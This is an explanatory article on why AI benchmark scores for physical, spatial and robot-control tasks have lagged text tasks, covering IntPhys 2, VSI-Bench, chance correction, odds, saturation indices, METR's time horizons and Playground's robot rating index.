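# Slow benchmark progress in spatial, physical and embodied reasoning tasks

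## What the benchmarks test and how speeds of progress can be compared

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare them with each other and over time. For several years, scores on text tasks, whose input and output are text or code, rose much faster than scores on tasks that involve judging physical events, finding a way through a building or handling objects. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the language model of that name scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Eight months earlier, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had tested the leading models of the day on 388 picture puzzles modelled on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 49.7%,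 while adults scored 94.1%. In a pilot comparison, the model came out about 20% behind six-year-olds. This pattern partly changed in autumn 2026, when GPT-6 Astra, controlling robots itself, matched or beat the best published results on most of the twelve benchmarks in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026).

### Four kinds of test

Some benchmarks test whether a system can tell possible physical events from impossible ones. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) does this with short videos made in a game engine, four for each scene. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. In two of the videos a brick blocks the path, so the ball should hit it and change course, and it is impossible for the ball to pass through. The other two videos show the same motions without the brick, so the straight path is possible and the sudden swerve is impossible. A system that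 has only learned that swerving balls look odd will therefore get half the answers wrong.

Predicting how a video will continue is a harder task. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) presents Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 real scenes filmed for this purpose. The system receives the first three seconds of a scene, or a single frame, and generates the next five seconds. In one scene, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a chain of dominoes, so the dominoes should fall only as far as the duck.

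Other tests concern space. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents VSI-Bench, which is built from videos of 288 real interiors. A typical question is how many metres separate the keyboard from the TV. Navigation benchmarks add movement. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in a simulated home where the model has to get to within one metre of a pillow. The model has no map or coordinates, only the view from its own camera, and furniture blocks the direct route.

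The last group covers handling objects. RoboDojo is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and its tasks include packing objects into a box, building a tower and folding clothes.

### The systems that take the tests

Multimodal language models accept images or video as well as text and usually answer in words. To test them on IntPhys 2, Bordes and colleagues gave them a video, said that it came from a simulator, and asked whether the events in it were plausible.

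Video generators produce moving pictures from a starting frame or clip. World models are a broader class of systems that learn to predict how a scene will change, sometimes given an action. Many of these systems cannot answer questions, so Bordes and colleagues adapted a method from infant research, in which psychologists measure how long a baby looks at a physically impossible event. The researchers cut each video into overlapping windows, usually of 16 to 32 frames. The model predicts the later part of each window from the earlier part, and the size of its error is used as the measure of surprise. A model that has learned the relevant physics should make larger errors on the impossible video than on the matching possible one.

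A robot policy turns camera images and the robot's state into actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that developers make by training a multimodal language model on recorded robot actions. The VLA π0.5 recurs throughout the robot studies. A general language model can also act as a robot policy if a harness (the software that connects a model to its observations, tools and permitted actions) converts its output into motor commands. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) distinguishes direct control, in which the language model generates the commands without help from a learned policy, from hybrid control. In the hybrid version of its object-handling tests, π0.5 proposes a sequence of movements and the language model accepts, changes or replaces it.

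### Correcting for chance

A raw percentage includes whatever guessing earns. On IntPhys 2 a coin-flipper gets 50%, which is the chance level of that test. Write s for the score and c for the chance level, both as fractions of 1. The corrected score is

(s − c)/(1 − c).

The formula comes from a simple model in which a test-taker knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest. The expected score is then s = k + (1 − k)c, which can be solved for k to give the expression above. On a two-choice test, a score of 55% becomes (0.55 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.10, one tenth of the way from guessing to perfect. Of the eight models that Bordes and colleagues tested in 2025, Meta's video predictor V-JEPA 2 did best, with 57.5%, or 0.15 after correction. Their human annotators scored 96.4%, or 0.93. The correction raises the ratio of the human score to the model's from about 1.7 to about 6.

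The right value of c is sometimes debatable. On IntPhys 2, Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. Guessing at random a dozen times on the 1,012 videos of the main set would typically give a best score of about 52.6%. That is a fairer baseline than 50% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest language model in the comparison, which scored 55.6%. Yang and colleagues give two baselines for VSI-Bench, one for picking at random and one for always giving the most frequent answer, and 7 of their 12 open-source models fell below the chance baseline. On most robot tasks, such as folding a shirt, random motion almost never succeeds, so c is close to zero, the correction changes almost nothing, and a score of 55% is a far better result than 55% on IntPhys 2.

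### Odds

A second defect of percentage points is that they understate progress near the top of the scale. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the failures, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, p/(1 − p), reflect this difference. The first rise increases the odds from 1 to 1.22, a factor of 1.2, and the second increases them from 9 to 19, a factor of 2.1.

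Scores on text and physical tasks have often been in different parts of the scale, which affects comparisons between them. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, against 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. That gain of 14.6 points multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 8.3, whereas the same gain from 40% would have multiplied them by 1.8. A chart in percentage points therefore understates recent progress on text tasks relative to any benchmark with scores in the middle range. Odds also magnify small gains at the bottom of the scale. A robot policy that improves from 1% to 2% success roughly doubles its odds, though few people would notice the improvement in practice.

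Scores on multiple-choice tests should be corrected for chance before their odds are compared. When accuracy on a two-choice test rises from 55% to 60%, the raw odds rise 1.2 times, but the corrected score doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 and its odds rise 2.25 times. Near the top of the scale, faulty questions make odds less informative. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, cites a review that found invalid-question rates of 2% to 42% in widely used benchmarks. If 4% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect system will score about 96%, and differences in odds above that level mean very little.

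### Saturation and stagnation

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. They convert this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the top five systems become impossible to tell apart. By this measure, nearly half of the 60 text benchmarks in their study showed saturation.

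The five best GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's announcement range from 93.7% to 96.0%, which gives an index of about 0.93. The five best IntPhys 2 scores in the 2025 tests ranged from 53.8% to 57.5%, which gives about 0.91. The two figures are almost equal, although systems were close to the maximum score on GPQA Diamond and had made little progress on IntPhys 2. Akhtar and colleagues call the second condition stagnation, meaning that the leading systems are statistically alike but well short of the ceiling. Scores can level off on a chart in either condition, so how high they are matters as much as how fast they are rising.

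The index also depends on how sample size is treated. Akhtar and colleagues base the uncertainty on the square root of the number of questions to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Using the full number instead lowers GPQA Diamond's index from 0.93 to about 0.34. That change left only 18.3% of their 60 benchmarks in the same category but hardly altered the ranking, so it is safer to read the index as a ranking.

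### Human baselines

The most common yardstick for physical and spatial tests is the human baseline, the score people reach on the same test. It depends heavily on who takes the test, which questions they answer and what procedure is used. People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 VSI-Bench questions. They scored between 94% and 100% on questions about layout and order of appearance, but their average was much lower because people are poor at estimating sizes and distances. The best model came much closer to them on those estimates. The reported human score of 96% on IntPhys 2 comes from a majority vote of three annotators. If their errors were independent, each annotator would need to be right only about 89% of the time to produce that score.

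Physics-IQ could not use human performance as its reference, because people cannot draw five seconds of video on request. Motamed and colleagues instead filmed every scene twice under the same conditions and set 100% at the level of agreement between the two takes. Dominoes, for example, do not fall in exactly the same way twice, and nobody can expect a model to predict the difference.

A model can also reach the human baseline on a benchmark without saturating it. In September 2026, Rasheed and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 on two-dimensional spatial reasoning and people scored 95.8. The next-best model scored 89.1, so the tests could still distinguish between models. On three-dimensional and multi-view questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.6 and people scored 94.1.

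### Scores without natural units

Most benchmarks lack a natural unit, and neither the chance correction nor the odds can supply one. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, describes the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks scored by the fraction completed. Whoever chooses the tasks decides, usually without meaning to, how many points each range of ability is worth. If 60 of the 300 problems in a mathematics benchmark depend on one skill, a model that acquires it will gain 20 percentage points, and progress will appear to accelerate suddenly. Lizka accepts that such scores can roughly rank systems and mark milestones, but doubts that they can show that progress is slowing or that a field is halfway to some goal.

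Robot benchmark scores depend on which tasks are chosen and how attempts are scored. The Galbot Team selected ten RoboDojo tasks according to how often π0.5 had already succeeded at them, and took six of the ten from the lowest band to leave room for improvement. π0.5 has a success rate of about 16% on that selection, and an easier selection would have raised the figure without any change to the policy. The same 50 attempts under hybrid control scored 48% when only finished tasks counted and 62.6 out of 100 when partial progress earned credit. Stanford HAI reports that robots score 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and 12% on real household tasks, and neither figure alone measures robot ability in general.

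Lower scores on spatial tasks also do not show that progress on them is slower. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes visual and spatial reasoning as lagging behind text-only reasoning but still growing rapidly from a lower base. In one example, Epoch staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appeared. The top models scored around 40%. Because this is a single result, it shows how well models performed in spring 2026 but not how fast they were improving.

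A few measures have clearer units, such as chess-style ratings and time horizons (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes half the time), although METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that horizons vary greatly between domains. For ordinary benchmarks, the more reliable comparisons are which system came first and when a score passed the human baseline.

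### Three proposed explanations

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the slower progress on physical and spatial tasks, each with different predictions. The first is that recordings of physical action are scarce, while text is abundant. If so, more data of the right kind should close the gap. The second is that a system that only watches cannot separate cause from correlation, in which case only systems that learn by acting will close the gap. Motamed and colleagues present both this argument and the opposing case. The third is that the gap comes from the benchmarks themselves, including their step limits, scoring rules and choice of tasks. If that is right, changing the test should change the gap even if the system stays the same.

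## Two measurements of speed, in 2025 and 2026

All three explanations assume that performance on physical tasks really did improve more slowly, which percentage scores cannot show. Two studies have tried to measure speed more directly. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares time horizons on nine benchmarks. Tesla's driving software took about 20 months to double its horizon, while language models took about four months on software tasks. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot policies, covers robot control up to November 2026. It found that the leading policy improved far more in three months than in the year before. The two studies use different units, so their results cannot be combined into a single figure for how fast robots are improving relative to language models.

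### How METR compared different kinds of task

METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks alone. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of 170 software tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours in length. Recognising a shell script, for example, takes a person three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, about 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled every 207 days on average, and probably faster from 2024.

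The cross-domain study applied the same idea to results that other groups had already published. It uses this model:

P = c + (1 − c) · σ(β · log₂(h/t))

P is the probability that the system succeeds at a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and h is the time horizon. The slope β describes how strongly success depends on task length, and c is the chance level. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and σ is one half. If guessing never succeeds, c is 0 and P is 50%. On a question with four options, c is 0.25 and P is 62.5%, the expected score of someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest. For AIME, a mathematics contest with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, METR set c to 1/1000.

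Leaving chance aside, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^β. On METR's software tasks β averaged about 0.6, so each doubling divided the odds by about 1.8. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length it completes four times out of five, would be about 12 minutes. That is a fifth of its 50% horizon, in line with the four- to sixfold difference that Kwa and colleagues found.

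Many leaderboards publish only a total score, which is not enough to determine both the horizon h and the slope β. For these, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and searched for the h at which the average predicted score matched the actual one. On METR's own software tasks, this shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. It worked less well on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, because the true slope there is much steeper. As a result, moderately better scores produced much longer horizons under the shortcut.

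The human times were often rough too. For LiveCodeBench, Thomas Kwa estimated about 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long similar ones had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. For OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, METR divided the lengths of recorded demonstrations by 0.72 because people completed only 72% of the tasks. METR therefore describes any single benchmark's result as noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern.

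### Text tasks and computer use

In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, a test of using websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at about the same rate. METR puts computer use about two years behind the text tasks. That estimate is consistent with the 40- to 100-fold difference, which is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months each.

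Spatial errors caused part of the gap on OSWorld. Of the 550 failed attempts its creators examined, more than 75% included inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps. METR doubts that this explains the similar gap on WebArena, where the model can read the structure of a page instead of looking at a picture. Whatever the cause, computer use in 2025 shows that models can be far behind on a kind of task without improving slowly at it.

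The size of the gap depends partly on whose completion times are used as the reference. When Kwa and colleagues tested real repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Changing the reference group could therefore shift a time horizon about tenfold, but even that would not close a gap of 40 to 100 times.

### How the driving figure is made

METR needed another method for driving. It took the average distance Tesla cars covered between disengagements, when the automated system stops driving and the person takes over. It weighted city and highway miles equally and converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways.

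If a car averages k minutes between disengagements and is equally likely to have one in any minute, its chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This chance falls to one half when t = k · ln 2, or about 0.69k, so a car that averages 100 minutes has a time horizon of about 69 minutes. Doubling the horizon means halving how often the driver has to take over.

The constant-risk assumption gives a different curve from the logistic one. A car's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, compared with a fifth for a language model with a β of 0.6. The driving and software figures therefore mean the same thing only at the 50% mark.

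Differences in doubling time compound over several years. In five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 32,768, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by a factor of eight. Starting from one hour, the faster trend would reach about 16 years of full-time work and the slower one a single working day. METR suggested that even domains with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years, but at the driving rate those horizons would grow only eightfold. The exact ratio between the two rates is uncertain because text tasks doubled every two to six months, which makes driving somewhere between three and ten times slower.

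All of these data cover a single product. The disengagement records come from a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps, and drivers might switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR considers the absence of Waymo, the driverless taxi company, a bigger problem, and thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo does not publish the necessary figures. It has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell how to interpret the claim.

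Driving is also the only physical task for which METR discusses the speed of progress. METR used the length of the demonstrations as the human time for 18 of RLBench's simulated manipulation tasks, but it draws no conclusion about progress on them. Its comparison is therefore good evidence that one driving system improved slowly up to 2025, but weak evidence about robots in general.

### Where length does not predict difficulty

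A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, β was below 0.25, meaning that doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

Questions about videos were the clearest failure. On the benchmark Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would put Gemini's horizon beyond 1,000 minutes. The decline might have been slight because long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. To test this, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, which marks the segments needed for each answer. Doubling the length of those segments lowered the success rate by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, a result also consistent with no effect. METR suspects that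 longer videos do not require more steps of reasoning, because the questions stay about the same length.

Many physical and spatial tests are likely to have the same problem. People answer in seconds when they watch a ball roll towards a brick or judge the distance from a keyboard to a TV, however hard the question is for a model. Human time would probably be a poor measure of difficulty for IntPhys 2 or VSI-Bench, so the speed of progress has to be measured from the scores.

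### The software trend in 2026

By early 2026 METR was running out of sufficiently hard software tasks. As METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains, most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, so METR added longer ones in an expanded suite called Time Horizon 1.1. That suite was nearly saturated within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

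The increase from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026 is 2.7 doublings in ten months, or one every 3.7 months. This is only a rough estimate, because the ends of the confidence interval give doubling times of about 2 and 6.5 months, and the suite changed between the two measurements. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and showed that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations,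 its staff found none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Slow progress is therefore not limited to physical tasks. The article connects the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for success. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics.

The speed of the software trend is more certain than the horizon of any particular model. METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because of its high scores on four machine-learning tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed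 by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the harder tasks went to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

The same doubling time can represent different amounts of progress, even when it is measured accurately. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Computer use had a horizon of around two minutes in 2025. If its tasks follow the same pattern, some of its rapid growth came from the range where difficulty hardly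 rises. For domains other than software, METR's time-horizon page still refers to the July 2025 comparison.

### Playground's Robot Intelligence Index

Robot policies are hard to compare because researchers rarely run them on the same tests. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a field with many benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards, partly because running the tests is expensive. A chess-style rating system can help because it can rank competitors that have never played each other, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents.

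Playground uses a scale of this kind, on which a lead of D points means odds of 10^(D/400) to 1 of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1. In October 2024 the best policy in the index was π0, the predecessor of π0.5, with about 1250 points. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, had 2051. The difference of about 801 points gives odds of about 100 to 1 that GPT-6.2 Astra will outscore π0.

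The leader's odds rose 2.4-fold from August 2025 to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. Dividing the final odds by these two gains gives a nearly fivefold rise over the index's first ten months.

| Period | Rise in the leader's odds | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to August 2025 | nearly 5 times | about 4.5 months |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | 2.4 times | about 9.5 months |
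| August to November 2026 | more than 9 times | about 4 weeks |

Playground fitted curves to all the leading policies instead of comparing endpoints, and obtained a doubling time of five months over the full two years and one of five weeks for the period since September. Both methods show a sharp acceleration. However, the year that Playground uses for comparison was the slowest part of the record, and progress had been about twice as fast before it. Most of the recent gain came from two models. Within eight days, Claude Fable 5.2 and then GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top rating by 281 points, which multiplied the leader's odds by five. The four successive leaders before them had stayed near odds of 20 to 1, less than double the August figure. Two releases so close together are weak evidence for a five-week doubling time. Specialised robot models continued to improve at the slower two-year rate.

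Playground also reports the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time, a measure that does not depend on rivals. Across the five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. The monthly gain therefore rose from less than one percentage point to six. A threshold can exaggerate a change, because a task that improves from 79% to 80% counts in full. Still, this acceleration is measured in completed tasks, so it is easier to interpret than the ratings.

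Precision tasks showed the largest change. Playground found no measurable progress on them between August 2025 and August 2026. The leader's odds then rose 21-fold in three months. But a model with high relative odds can still fail often. On RoboDojo-RC's real robots, the best language model fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks.

### Has robot skill outrun coding skill?

Language models usually control a robot by writing code, so models that code better should also control robots better. Playground tested this by comparing 21 language models' index ratings with their average percentiles across 13 coding benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical order.

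Playground then fitted a line through the 13 models released before October 2026 and checked where the newer ones fell. GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above the line, or about nine times the expected odds, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above it, or about three times the expected odds. GPT-6.2 Sol was 237 points above, but its result was based on a single robot benchmark. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed close to the line. Playground concludes from this that robot skill is now improving faster than coding skill.

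An average percentile cannot exceed 100, and once a model outperforms most others, even a large improvement in programming raises its percentile only slightly. A rating has no such limit, so strong new models could land above the fitted line even if their robot skill had grown exactly in step with their coding skill. GPT-6.2 Astra gained only 7 percentile points over GPT-6 Astra but 317 rating points.

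Gemini's results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Gemini 4 Carbon reached the 84th percentile, almost level with GPT-6.2 Astra at the 86th. That was 20 percentile points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, but its rating rose by only 70 points. Playground also repeated the fit with each coding benchmark separately. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 400 to 550 points above the fitted line on every benchmark that listed it, while earlier models were typically within 90 to 160 points of the line. Adding a general measure of intelligence reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's lead only slightly, to 362 points.

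The gap for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore probably real, although a line based on 13 models cannot determine its size precisely. Playground's wording is still too broad. The comparison shows that two new models control robots better than their coding scores would predict, while other new models do not. It does not measure how fast coding ability was improving. Playground believes that developers have begun training their models specifically to control robots, but acknowledges that public results cannot yet identify the cause. The company sells evaluations of robot models and has a commercial interest in drawing attention to its index.

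### Why the two doubling times cannot be compared

METR's four-month doubling for software is in the length of task that a system can complete, while Playground's five-week doubling for robots is in how reliably one policy beats another. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that robots are now improving faster.

Small but consistent gains can produce very large changes in a rating. If one policy succeeds in 30% of attempts on every benchmark and its successor in 33%, the successor's odds of outscoring it can exceed 100 to 1, given enough attempts. On METR's model with a β of 0.6, the same improvement would lengthen the time horizon by only about 17%.

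Playground's own forecast contains a similar difference. If the pace since September continues for a year, Playground expects the best system to complete nine in ten of RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks, up from one in ten, which would raise the odds of success 81-fold. Over the same year, a five-week doubling time would multiply the odds of outscoring a rival by about 1,350.

To compare robot control with text tasks in a common unit, researchers would have to time people on the robot tasks and fit a curve like METR's to each policy's results. They would also need to check that tasks that take people longer are harder for robots. A robot may fail at a grasp that takes a person two seconds but complete a long series of simple movements. If so, a time horizon would be as misleading for robots as it is for video.

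## Judging whether a video is physically possible

The main test of whether AI systems can recognise impossible events is IntPhys 2, which Bordes and colleagues released on June 11, 2025. None of the eight models they compared scored above 58%, although one had almost solved the previous version of the benchmark.

### From infants to machines

The test is based on violation of expectation, a method psychologists use that measures how long infants look at events. If infants look longer at an impossible event than at a matching possible one, they probably did not expect the impossible event. The method needs no language, so psychologists have used it to study whether five-month-olds understand that objects continue to exist out of sight.

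*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes a typical violation from the original IntPhys, in which an object disappears behind a screen and reappears somewhere else. If the screen covers two places, the object can start in either one and be in either one when the screen comes down, which gives four clips. The object stays in place in two of them and jumps to the other place in the other two. Each opening occurs once in a possible clip and once in an impossible one, and so does each ending. No single frame shows whether a clip is possible, so a system has to compare frames from before the screen goes up with frames from after it comes down. Both versions of IntPhys use matched sets of four clips for this reason.

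Language models answer a question about each clip, while a video predictor gets a surprise score, which is its error in predicting the later frames. When the clip shows an object disappearing, this score is meaningful only if the earlier frames include the object before it disappears. Otherwise the predictor has no information about where the object was, and both endings are equally surprising. A model that handles only 16 frames can cover a longer period by skipping frames, but this makes the motion jerky and harder to predict.

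Prediction error also depends on how complicated a scene looks. A possible clip of a busy street may produce a larger error than an impossible clip of a bare table. Comparing two matched clips removes most of this problem, because they differ only in the event that breaks the rule. Judging single clips is harder, since one threshold has to work for every scene. Bordes and colleagues found that predictors did slightly better than chance on pairs and were closer to chance on single clips, the format in which people took the test.

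### What IntPhys 2 changed

IntPhys 2 tests four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight (permanence), keep their shape and structure (immutability), move along unbroken paths (continuity) and cannot pass through each other (solidity). It has 1,416 clips of about ten seconds each, with 60 for calibration, 1,012 in the main set and 344 in a held-out set with private answers. In the main set, easy clips show brightly coloured shapes in simple settings, medium clips add textures and more varied backgrounds, and hard clips show realistic objects in complex scenes.

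The human annotators first watched ten clips they knew to be plausible, then rated others on a four-point scale. Their accuracy varied little with difficulty, at 96.2% on easy clips, 97.8% on medium and 95.5% on hard. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 64.4% on easy clips to 54.5% on hard ones, while V-JEPA 2's rose from 54.0% to 59.4%. Visual complexity therefore does not make the task harder for every kind of model.

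| System | Main set | Held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% | not reported |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 52.3% | 49.1% | not reported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.3% | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
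| People | 96.4% | 92.4% | not reported |

The first four systems are language models and the next four are predictors. The held-out scores are fairer because Bordes and colleagues ran each model only once on that set, with the settings that had worked best on the main set. The two top systems stayed at about 56%. On 344 clips, random guessing would score more than five points above or below 50% about one time in 20, so their small advantage over chance is not quite certain.

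V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys but 53.8% on IntPhys 2. The first score had seemed to show that watching video was enough to learn basic physics. Meta trained the model on ordinary video without labels (self-supervised learning). It predicts the missing parts of a video in a compressed form that it has learned, instead of pixel by pixel.

Bordes and colleagues replaced the original's plain scenes with photorealistic ones, added moving cameras that can hide an object by turning away from it, and kept objects out of sight for longer. Camera movement does not explain the drop, because the predictors were also near chance when the camera stayed still. Realism does not seem to explain it either, since V-JEPA scored only 52% on the easy clips. Bordes and colleagues point to memory as a notable factor, because the model has to keep track of a hidden object for longer. This is plausible,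 but the comparison does not separate the effect of memory from that of the other changes.

Memory cannot fully explain the language models' low scores, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.4% even on the original IntPhys, where V-JEPA was nearly perfect.

### Where the surprise comes from

A predictor can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. The usual surprise score averages the error over the whole clip, so a larger error in an irrelevant part of the background can outweigh the error where the impossible event happens. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) compared the usual score with one taken only from the region of the impossible event. For a small V-JEPA model trained on video from children's head cameras, the two scores led to different verdicts on 28.7% of the pairs in Physical Concepts, another set of matched clips.

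V-JEPA's success on the original IntPhys was not necessarily an accident. When the researchers calculated surprise from only the relevant region, two larger models kept relatively high accuracy on the principle that objects do not change their properties. But all four models in the study scored below 50% on whether a moving object keeps its direction, whichever way the researchers calculated surprise. A high overall score can hide failures on particular principles, and models may get some answers right for reasons that have little to do with physics.

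### Models that nearly always answer "possible"

On a test with equal numbers of possible and impossible clips, a language model can score 50% by guessing or by giving the same answer every time. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two cases by reporting accuracy separately for possible and impossible clips. InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, was right about 93.5% of the possible clips in IntPhys 2 and 6.9% of the impossible ones. It therefore answered "impossible" for 6.5% of possible clips and 6.9% of impossible ones, so its answers contained almost no information about whether a clip was possible.

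Zhao and colleagues attribute this to expectations that override the visual evidence. In one of their clips, dominoes fall although the ball never touches them, and GPT-4o explained the fall as a transfer of energy from the ball. Their benchmark, PriorPair, uses matched pairs of clips and counts a pair as correct only if the model judges both clips correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 32.7% and GPT-4o got 31.0%.

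Bad reasoning accounts for only part of the problem. InternVL2.5-8B correctly described the decisive event in only nine of the 127 impossible clips in PriorPair's test set, and it still called six of those nine plausible. In most of the clips, the model didn't report the violation, so it couldn't reason about it.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the model on 660 pairs, teaching it to describe what it saw before giving a verdict. Its score rose from 13.1% to 45.8% on PriorPair, but only from 50.2% to 51.1% on IntPhys 2, where it judged 45.5% of possible clips and 56.7% of impossible ones correctly. Zhao and colleagues count the IntPhys 2 result as transfer because the model had largely lost its bias towards answering "possible", although it was barely better at telling the clips apart.

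Changing the question can remove the bias toward approving videos, without any training. In one *PhysVista* (2026) task, the model must choose the more plausible of two videos, so it cannot approve both.

### Is the problem in the vision or the language?

GRASP, an older benchmark of simple simulated scenes, helps locate the failure because it tests basic vision separately. Its first level asks about colour, shape, movement and direction. The second has 4,096 clips of 16 physical scenes, and half of the clips show impossible events, such as a ball stopping in mid-air. People score about 80% on the second level. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) tested three families of open models and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and none exceeded 54%. The open models reached at most about 52% on IntPhys 2.

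The researchers also asked the largest open models to describe a clip in which an orange ball rolls up a ramp without slowing down. Every model either described things that were not there or missed key parts of the scene. The models made similar errors on many clips. A model that does not detect the ball's constant speed lacks the evidence it needs to judge the clip impossible.

Of the three model families, only Qwen 2.5 VL was nearly perfect at basic vision. It averaged 99.7% on the first level when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers instead of letting it write freely. The largest InternVL and LLaVA models never scored above 47% when asked which of four directions a ball was rolling, where guessing would score 25%. These two may have failed the physics questions partly because they couldn't follow the motion.

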